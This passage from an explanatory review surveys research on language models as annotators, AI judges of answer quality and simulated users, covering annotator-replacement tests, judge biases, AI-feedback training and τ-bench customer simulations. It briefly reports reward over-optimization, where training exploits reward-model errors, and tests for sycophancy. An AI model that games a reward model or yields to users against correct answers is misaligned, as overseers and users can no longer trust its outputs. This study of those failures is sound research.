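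| Person left out | Model at least as good | Person at least as good | Result with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 92% | 86% | Model wins |
| Ben | 92% | 90% | Model wins |
| Cara | 92% | 98% | Model doesn't win |

The model trails Cara by 6 points, which is within the margin, but with only 100 comments the true gap could easily be more than 10. The model still passes because it has two wins out of three.

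The model would win against all three annotators with the 20-point margin for experts but against none without a margin, because leads of 6 and 2 points could be luck. The result therefore depends heavily on the margin, and the test is most lenient when the model replaces experts. That leniency makes sense for the budget but not necessarily for the quality of the labels. Passing also means only that the model is an acceptable substitute for a typical annotator, so a researcher who could hire more people like Cara might do better to hire them.

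Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. Experts were harder to replace than crowdworkers, even though the margin was wider for experts. The table shows the number of datasets on which models passed when prompted with instructions but no examples.

| Human annotators | Datasets | GPT-4o passed | At least one model passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Skilled annotators | 3 | 2 | 3 |
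| Experts | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are small, and the tasks differed as well as the annotators. GPT-4o-mini passed on summary ratings, one of the expert datasets where every model had failed, after four examples were added to the prompt. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where the models passed on questions about color but struggled with questions about shape.

### What newer models can replace

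*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a revised method that doesn't require the same people to label every item. The method repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement changes. Agreement is scored 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. A model passes if it reliably lowers agreement by less than a tenth of the distance between the human score and 1. If people score 0.60, for example, the drop must be less than 0.04.

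The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. When the models reasoned step by step, they passed in 35 percent of the 201 model-dataset pairs. They passed in 47 percent when the best of up to five kinds of prompt was counted for each pair, though picking the best result inflates the pass rate a little. These percentages include some small models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one kind of prompt, and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17.

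Results varied widely by task. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, where replacing a person's label with a model's raised agreement from 0.72 to between 0.77 and 0.79. With step-by-step reasoning, no model passed on persuasiveness, hate speech or expert ratings of image captions. None passed on a dataset about loneliness either, where agreement among people was 0.90 and the best model lowered it to 0.61.

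One set of photographs had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could use it to check the test itself. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, who was right 94 percent of the time. Eight of those nine passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### How the choice of model changes a study's conclusions

A model that labels most texts correctly can still bias a study's results if it makes mistakes more often on one group of texts than on another. Suppose 30 percent of the sentences in both Conservative and Labour manifestos take a right-wing position on the economy. A model labels 1,000 Labour sentences perfectly but wrongly labels 100 out of 1,000 Conservative sentences as right-wing. Its accuracy is 95 percent, but its labels show a false ten-point difference between the parties that is highly statistically significant.

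Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions caused by the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intended or not. To measure how often this happens, they had 18 models repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, and compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

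| Wrong conclusion | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Found a difference where human labels showed none | 26% | 26% |
| Missed a difference that human labels showed | 32% | 59% |
| Found a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% |
| Overall risk | 31% | 50% |

The first row covers hypotheses for which the human labels showed no difference, and the next two cover hypotheses for which the labels did show one. The overall risk weights both kinds of hypothesis equally. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models.

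By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could usually get the result they wanted. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98 percent of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68 percent. Using only the seven best models still left about 70 percent of the null results open to a false finding. Readers of the published study could not tell that the researcher had picked a combination for its result, because each of these models and prompts looks like a reasonable choice.

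The figures for accidental errors probably overstate the problem somewhat. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as wrong if its p-value crossed the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so a shift from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as an error. The risk was highest near this threshold, where a second team of human annotators would surely have reversed some results too. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But Baumann and colleagues left out texts on which the annotators disagreed, and most real projects can't avoid such texts.

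Researchers can limit the damage by choosing the model and prompt before they see any results, and by reporting whether the conclusion holds with other models and prompts. They can also use a sample of human labels to correct the estimates statistically. However, Baumann and colleagues found 85 papers that recommended models for annotation, and 48 of them disregarded validation of the labels.

### How much demographics explain

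For ratings of offensiveness or politeness, there may be no single right label to check against. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated a crude comment about male politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. All the men chose the second or third point on a five-point scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive. The men and women had the same average rating. A single label would hide the difference in spread, though with so few raters that difference may be due to chance.

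A persona-conditioned annotator is a model that receives a persona prompt and then rates a text as that kind of person would. It can work only as well as the persona's traits predict real people's ratings. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this by dividing the variation in ratings into three parts:

$$\text{rating} = \text{effect of the text} + \text{effect of the rater's traits} + \text{everything else}$$

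Across ten datasets, the recorded traits explained between 0.5 and 10.6 percent of the variation. For one set of offensiveness ratings, traits explained 3 percent, differences between the texts explained 29 percent, and neither explained the remaining 68 percent. The traits and attitudes recorded in a 2012 election survey explained 72 percent of the variation in presidential votes. This helps explain why personas can predict votes well but ratings badly.

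Hu and Collier's regression may miss some effects because it ignores combinations of traits, but the language models didn't detect much more. Persona prompts modestly improved their predictions on average. GPT-4's predictions improved for irony but got slightly worse for toxicity.

Giving a model a persona can also make its ratings less like those of the people the persona describes. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open-weight models on offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, and scored from 0 to 1 how closely the predicted ratings matched those of each demographic group. Without a persona, the models generally matched white, college-educated annotators best. Telling post-trained models to rate offensiveness as a Black annotator lowered their match with Black annotators by 0.074. Telling them to rate it as a woman or as an Asian annotator lowered their match with that group by 0.035 in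 each case.

The reason seems to be that the models caricature the groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than the average annotator did, but giving the models a Black persona raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet a woman's persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Post-training is a likely cause, because the ratings of base versions of the same models, which had no post-training, came closer to every group's ratings when the models were given that group's persona.

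Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a model can often predict a group's average judgment better than individual people can, including members of the group, because its estimates vary less. Suppose each member's rating typically differs from the group's average by 1 point, while a model's estimate is off by 0.5. The model then predicts the average better than one typical member does. But averaging the ratings of n independent members reduces their error to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four members do as well as the model and five do better. The model's advantage is compatible with the harm that Occhipinti and colleagues found, since a model can estimate the group's average better than a single Black annotator can and still do worse with the persona than without it.

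### Learning from a person's past labels

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* that adding demographics to a model of individual annotators didn't significantly improve its predictions of what they would label as toxic.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model predicts a person's labels better from their demographics or from how they labeled other texts. They trained Llama 3 8B on labels from 2,614 annotators across five subjective tasks. One version was given only the text, another was also given the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and a third was given the text and an annotator ID, which let it learn how each person tends to label. When the models predicted the same annotators'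 labels on new texts, demographics helped a little and the ID helped much more. Using both was no better than using the ID alone.

Neither identification numbers nor demographics noticeably helped the model predict ratings by annotators who weren't in the training data. An identification number can't help with a new annotator, but demographics should have helped if the model had learned how they relate to ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics had mainly helped with people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, so the model had apparently used the combination to identify individuals.

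These annotators were all in the United States, and an earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues found instead that demographics were more useful than identification numbers. If past labels do predict better than demographics, a new annotator has to label some examples before a model can predict the rest. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) proposes turning a person's ratings into a written description of their values and predicting further ratings from it. Unlike an identification number, this description could be used by a model that had never encountered the person.

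### When disagreement is the data

A model's label can replace a person's when annotators share a standard, the model has passed a test against people on about 100 items from the same task, and the study's conclusion doesn't depend on which good model or prompt is used. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and even random labels can pass it when agreement is below 0.1.

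If the purpose is to learn whom a comment offends, a model's passing the test can be misleading. Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of annotators with different views, one larger than the other. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. A moderation team that relied on the first model would miss the smaller group's objections.

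Omar and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version of the test, in which a model also fails if it makes the labels noticeably more consistent than people's. A team could also run the test separately within each group. This requires at least three labels per item from members of every group, so the team can't confirm that a model represents a minority's views without first asking members of that minority.

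## How well do AI judges predict which answers people prefer?

AI judges agree with a person's choice between two answers about as often as another person does. They have become much better at recognizing correct answers, but their agreement with human preferences has barely risen, partly because people disagree with one another. Predicting a particular person's choices is still hard.

### How a judge works

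An AI judge receives a question, one or more answers and instructions on what makes an answer good. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives each answer a score, such as 7 out of 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between the two methods. Comparing every pair among 20 AI systems takes 190 comparisons per question, while grading takes 20 scores, but scores can miss small differences and may shift when a different model is the judge. Developers use the results to rank systems or to train a reward model.

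Any capable assistant can act as a judge with the right prompt. Other judges, such as JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus, are specially trained for the task (*FairJudge*, 2026). Reward models are the most common judges trained on human comparisons. They score each answer separately (*JudgeBench*, 2024).

### Agreement with human choices

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with two sets of human votes. The first came from 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared six models' answers to MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions. In one question, the model must write a blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with A. The second set came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and vote before they learn the models' names.

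On the first part of each MT-Bench question, GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. These figures leave out ties and cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement was 66 percent for GPT-4 and 63 percent between people. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models being compared, from 70 percent for evenly matched models to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones.

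As in the study of life stories, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by picking the more popular answer. If 90 percent of people preferred the same answer on each question, this judge would match 90 percent of them, while two people would agree only 82 percent of the time. When people agree 81 percent of the time, a judge can match their preferences at most about 89 percent of the time, or less if some questions divide people evenly and others hardly at all.

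Newer models have not come much closer to this limit. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, and on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct. They switched off the models' reasoning to make the comparison fair. The table shows how often some of the judges matched the labels.

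| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 96.4% |

Over two years, AI judges improved by about 30 points at judging correctness but by less than two at predicting human preferences. A developer choosing a judge for math answers would therefore learn almost nothing from MT-Bench. Its human votes are also from 2023 and compare models that are very weak by today's standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people's standards have since risen, so a judge that matches the old votes may not match new ones as well.

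Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement makes judges look too good because some of it is luck. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the judge's verdicts match the human labels, and $p_e$ is how often they would match by luck alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of the gap, since 85 percent agreement on an even choice between two options gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85 percent figure excludes and kappa seems to include. If chance agreement with three options is one in three, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67 percent agreement, close to what Zheng and colleagues found when they counted ties.

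Agreement is also lower on everyday questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a single judge agreed with the visitor's vote in about 68 percent of 4,676 Chatbot Arena matchups. Averaging three judges and five versions of the prompt raised this to only 69.6 percent. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from errors that the judges share or from visitors' own tastes, rather than from a particular judge or prompt.

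Agreement with a majority vote can make an AI judge seem better than a human rater when the two are about equal. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge of argument quality matched the majority of human raters 72 percent of the time, while two raters agreed only 56 percent of the time. But if every pair of arguments divided people 67 to 33, which would explain the 56 percent, the judge would agree with a single person about 57 percent of the time, almost the same rate as another person.

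Tests of reward models have become harder too. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that models score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench. Most questions now have one good answer and three bad ones instead of one of each, so guessing is right 25 percent of the time, down from 50. This change alone would lower a score of 90 percent on the old test by about 5 points, so most of the drop comes from harder material.

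### Training with AI feedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, used a model's verdicts to train an assistant. In *Constitutional AI*, they drew up about ten principles and had a model choose which of two answers to a harmful request followed a principle better. They trained one reward model on these verdicts and on human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. However, the judging model's task was to apply the developers' principles rather than predict what raters would choose.

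Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared human and AI feedback directly. A Google model, PaLM 2, explained which of two answers was better and then assigned a probability to each. The researchers repeated this with the answers in reverse order, averaged the probabilities and trained a reward model on them. They then used it to train a smaller assistant, and trained another assistant on human labels in the same way. People judged the results:

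| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When people directly compared the two assistants' summaries and helpful answers, they did not significantly prefer either assistant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

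The AI labels matched human choices only 78 percent of the time for summaries, and about 70 percent for the other tasks. Yet they worked about as well as human labels in training, perhaps because random errors partly cancel out. If a judge gets a quarter of its labels wrong at random, an answer that 60 percent of people prefer still wins 55 percent of the time. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so if a judge always favors long answers, training on its labels will make the assistant write long answers.

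### AlpacaFarm, a simulation of human raters

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted to know which training method would work best with human feedback without paying for it each time. In *AlpacaFarm*, they therefore tried to imitate human raters' inconsistency as well as their typical preferences.

Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated raters from three OpenAI models: GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older Davinci003. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two of them asked the model to prefer long or short answers. To imitate people who contradict themselves, the researchers also replaced half of the training labels with coin tosses. Because a coin toss is wrong half the time, this flipped 25 percent of the labels. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 for labels from crowdworkers.

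Without the flips, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for another person. Dubois and colleagues then ranked 11 models, including ones trained with different methods, once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without models such as ChatGPT that the team evaluated but didn't train. The simulation was less reliable about the size of differences between models. Against Davinci003, ChatGPT won 61 percent of comparisons with simulated raters and 53 percent with human raters, while the best model the team trained won 47 percent with simulated raters and 55 percent with human raters.

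The flipped labels mattered because of over-optimization, in which more training against a reward model eventually makes answers worse. A reward model's score for an answer y can be written as

$$\hat R(y) = R(y) + e(y)$$

where R is how much people really like the answer and e is the reward model's error. Suppose an assistant writes n answers and the one with the highest score wins. With a few answers, the winner is usually a good one. With a thousand, it may be one whose error happens to be very large. Inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, so this problem appears sooner.

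With human feedback, the models improved up to a point and then got worse. The simulation with flipped labels reproduced this pattern, but feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt didn't, even though it agreed with people as often as the simulation did. GPT-4's labels were too consistent, with a new label differing from the majority of three others 10 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for people. A researcher relying on the single GPT-4 prompt would have concluded that the models could be optimized much further without getting worse.

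This success is weaker evidence than it seems because the simulation didn't predict the decline independently. Dubois and colleagues chose a flip rate of 25 percent because it was the lowest rate they tried that produced the decline. Without flips, the 13 raters didn't produce it.

The more realistic simulation, with its noisy labels, was worse for training an assistant that people would use. The starting model beat Davinci003 in 44 percent of human comparisons. Its win rate was 43 percent after training on the noisy labels, 50 percent after training on GPT-4's consistent labels, and 55 percent after training on human labels. A developer therefore needs realistic noise to compare training methods, but consistent labels to train a product.

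### Position, length and style

Position bias is a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question and had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for both orders 65 percent of the time. An early version of Claude did so 24 percent of the time and favored whichever answer came first 75 percent of the time.

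Norman and colleagues also presented each pair in both orders, and measured how far the share of wins for the first position was from one half:

$$\text{position bias} = |P(\text{first position wins}) - 0.5|$$

The score ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69 percent of the time. Qwen was also among the most consistent judges when it received the same pair in the same order again, so repeating a test without swapping the answers doesn't reveal this bias. A judge can also score zero while favoring the first position on some questions and the second on others. Researchers therefore also count how often swapping the answers changes the verdict. Swapping changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict in 8 percent of cases on MT-Bench and 25 percent on JudgeBench.

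The usual correction for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if it picks the same answer both times. This doubles the number of queries, and it turns inconsistent verdicts into ties without showing which answer people would prefer. Putting the answers in random order takes half as many queries and works for rankings based on many comparisons, but any single verdict may still be biased.

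To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9 percent of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between any judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the answers (at most 0.01).

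Whether to correct a judge for a bias that people share depends on whether the judge is meant to predict their choices or to identify the better answer. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62 percent of the time, and the simulated raters did so 64 percent of the time. A judge that ignores length may be fairer, but it will predict such people's choices less well. The same applies to style. People chose answers with lists 69 percent of the time and the simulated raters 63 percent, so the simulation understated people's preference for lists.

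Some corrections target the judge's reasoning or its internal workings. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on math answers, it accepted wrong ones in 14 of 20 cases, apparently because the answers misled it. This fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution for reference. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) locates internal signals behind position and length bias in open-weight models and switches them off. Judges may also favor answers from their own or related models, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct this.

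### Whose preferences?

Most judges predict a single verdict for everyone. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can miss. In the study, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones. Up to four models answered each participant's opening message, and the participant rated each answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The models were told to use at most 50 words, which limited the effect of length on the ratings.

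The ranking of models changed with the participants and the topic. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not when people could talk about anything. GPT models ranked much lower than they did on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask more about coding and other practical tasks. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings based on 100 random participants also varied a lot. Formatting, length and refusals together explained only 6 percent of the variation in ratings.

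In the US sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45 percent of the time against three randomly chosen others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction was higher than when a representative group of 100 Americans did, but non-white people were worse off. An AI judge's high average agreement with people could likewise hide poor agreement with some groups. PRISM covers only English-speaking online workers, so differences across the world's population may be larger.

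### Predicting one person's choices

A personalized judge predicts the choices of a particular person, usually from examples of their earlier choices. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of answers for helpfulness or harmlessness and could also choose "neutral". The researchers recorded the annotators' clicks and had them explain their choices aloud while watching a replay.

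In He and colleagues' recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received eight examples of a person's choices and explanations. It correctly predicted 58 percent of their harmlessness judgments and 56 percent of their helpfulness judgments, 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points more than without the examples. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The explanations helped most, but they took about five times as long to collect as the click records. Including the click records often made predictions worse.

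Examples from the person being predicted worked only 3 to 4 points better on average than examples from someone else. This comparison matters because any examples may help a model understand the task. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) applies the same check to reward models by scoring one user's choices with another user's preferences.

Averaged over all 64 setups, the personalized judges did not significantly beat a program that always guessed each person's most frequent verdict. The setup He and colleagues recommend may well beat it, but they picked that setup after seeing the results. When a person disagreed with the majority, the judges predicted their verdict 36 to 37 percent of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. This is thin evidence of personalization, though He and colleagues count it as evidence because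 a judge that followed the majority would always be wrong in these cases. The models were old, and the researchers didn't measure how consistently people would repeat their own verdicts.

Results for newer models suggest that greater capability alone won't solve the problem. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, was less than 76 percent accurate in every subject area, and larger models were not reliably better. A larger model may know more about what people like in general, but it still has to learn what a particular person likes. He and colleagues found that people who often chose "neutral" or disagreed with others were the hardest to predict, so a personalized judge works worst for the people an ordinary judge already represents badly.

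## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Language models that play users are usually more polite, wordier and more forthcoming than real users, so AI systems tend to succeed more often with simulated users. Training a model on real users' messages makes it sound much more human, but such models often leave out part of what they are supposed to ask for.

Developers need simulated users because each message in a conversation depends on the one before. In a recorded conversation, a customer may write "the blue one" because the old system asked about color. A new system might ask for an order number instead, and the recording has no answer to that.

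### A customer-service test

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test with 115 tasks for an online store and 50 for an airline. It tests agents, which here are models that can take actions such as looking up or changing an order. One store task works like this:

1. GPT-4 receives a goal and some facts that the agent doesn't see. It plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the store allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and "very brief".
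2. The simulated Davis writes the first message. The agent has the store's rules, which allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, and tools for reading and changing the store's database.
3. The two exchange messages until the simulated customer ends the conversation.
4. A program checks that the only change to the database is the return of the water bottle, and that the agent's messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both are true.

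Each task has a single correct outcome, so the same check applies even when the conversation varies. But the check misses some mistakes. For example, an agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the rules and still pass.

A simulated customer can also repeat a task without remembering it, which makes it possible to measure an agent's consistency. If c of n attempts succeed, the chance that k attempts picked at random all succeed is

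$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in four of eight attempts scores 50 percent for one attempt but only 21 percent for two, because both must succeed. In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61 percent of the store tasks on a single attempt but scored only about 25 percent for eight.

Later versions make the customer more complex. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as in a technical support call. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds customers' emotions.

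### Too polite and too complete

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 Americans and 31 models play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. The table compares the people's messages with GPT-4o's.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
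| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| suggest trying something else | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence and added that it unfortunately didn't remember the order number. The person took eight turns to finish the task, and GPT-4o took three.

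Newer models also reveal too much too early. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026), people's first messages contained an average of 56 percent of what they wanted, compared with 70 to 77 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Simulated users can also narrate too much. In the visual tasks of *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), 23.8 percent of their remarks described what they were about to do, compared with 1.3 percent of people's remarks.

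A likely cause is that models learn to be helpful in post-training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) showed that this habit persists when a model plays a user. In its test conversations, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question about 61 percent of the time. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had.

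Simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared coding sessions with real and simulated users, and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But a simulator that seems real to readers may still react to the wrong things.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this question with conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats with ChatGPT. In each conversation, the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang had models write the user's next message and measured how often those messages disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on the user's view.

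| Who replied | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |

The simulators pushed back more than real users did here, and Luna did so equally often whether or not the assistant agreed with the user. Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant seemed to be right. In one conversation, a user argued that, as seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

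This matters for tests of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to give in to users. A simulated user that mainly objects to errors doesn't test whether an assistant will stick to a correct answer under pressure. The result for Luna is uncertain because AI judges labeled the replies. When Huang tried two other judges, the gap between Luna and real users was in the same direction with one and almost absent with the other.

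### Success with simulated and real customers

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6 percent of the tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models in that role, up to 77.8 percent. The people were acting, and the researchers removed sessions in which an AI judge rated the acting as poor, so customers with real problems may be even harder to help.

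The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They considered the agent successful in 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 percent of those that passed. Customers can't see the database and may be happy with a refund that the rules forbid, so a developer needs both the automatic check and users' judgments.

The model that plays the user also affects the result. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent in the 115 store tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that switched from the first to the second could mistake the increase for an improvement in its agent.

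Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from ones the agent never completed with simulated customers to ones it always completed. The overall simulated success rate was 50 percent by design. With Americans it was 45.2 percent, but the gaps at individual levels were much larger. On the hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 31 percent of the time with people and never with simulated customers. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded only 39 percent of the time with people.

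The gap on the hardest tasks may be partly due to chance, because Seshadri and colleagues based the levels on only five simulated attempts per task. An agent that can complete a task 20 percent of the time will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time. This kind of chance doesn't easily explain the gap at the 60 percent level, though that level had only three tasks.

The agent's success also varied between groups of people. It succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent, though the second comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A test with one simulated customer would not show the difference between dialects, and its success rate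 would be much closer to the rate for the Standard American English speakers than to the rate for the African American Vernacular English speakers.

Testing with simulated customers can also lead developers to focus on the wrong problems. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49 percent of the simulated conversations but only 24 percent of those with people. When the customers were people, they usually caused the failure themselves, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect how it handles confused customers.

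Prompting models to act more like real users has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as they wanted, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people. Its overall similarity to people, on an index from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Even an unrealistic simulator may be good enough to compare systems. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) tests AI interviewers on simulated interviewees. Its results had a correlation of 0.74 or higher with those of human studies on 10 of 12 measures.

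### Models trained to play users

Instead of telling an assistant to act like a user, Naous and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model called UserLM-8b on the users' side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarized what each user wanted. The new model then learned to predict every user message from this summary and the conversation so far:

$$P(u_t \mid z, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

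Here z is the summary, and u and a are the user's and assistant's messages. After the assistant's last message, the model learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation. The summaries left out details because a model given a complete description would repeat it. Starting training from a base model worked better than starting from an assistant model.

As the assistant in 65 math and coding tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent when GPT-4o also simulated the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they didn't test the tasks with people. UserLM-8b also gave the assistant less of the necessary information than GPT-4o did and added more requirements of its own, such as not using certain built-in functions. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures.

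The results from τ-bench support this suspicion. The agent did worse with UserLM-8b and three other specialized models than with people, while it did better with most general-purpose models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower performance to the specialized models' difficulty in following a complex role. UserLM-8b sometimes even introduced itself as a customer service agent.

Gul and colleagues tried to fix this with UserLM-2.0, released in October 2026. After similar training on WildChat, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

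$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

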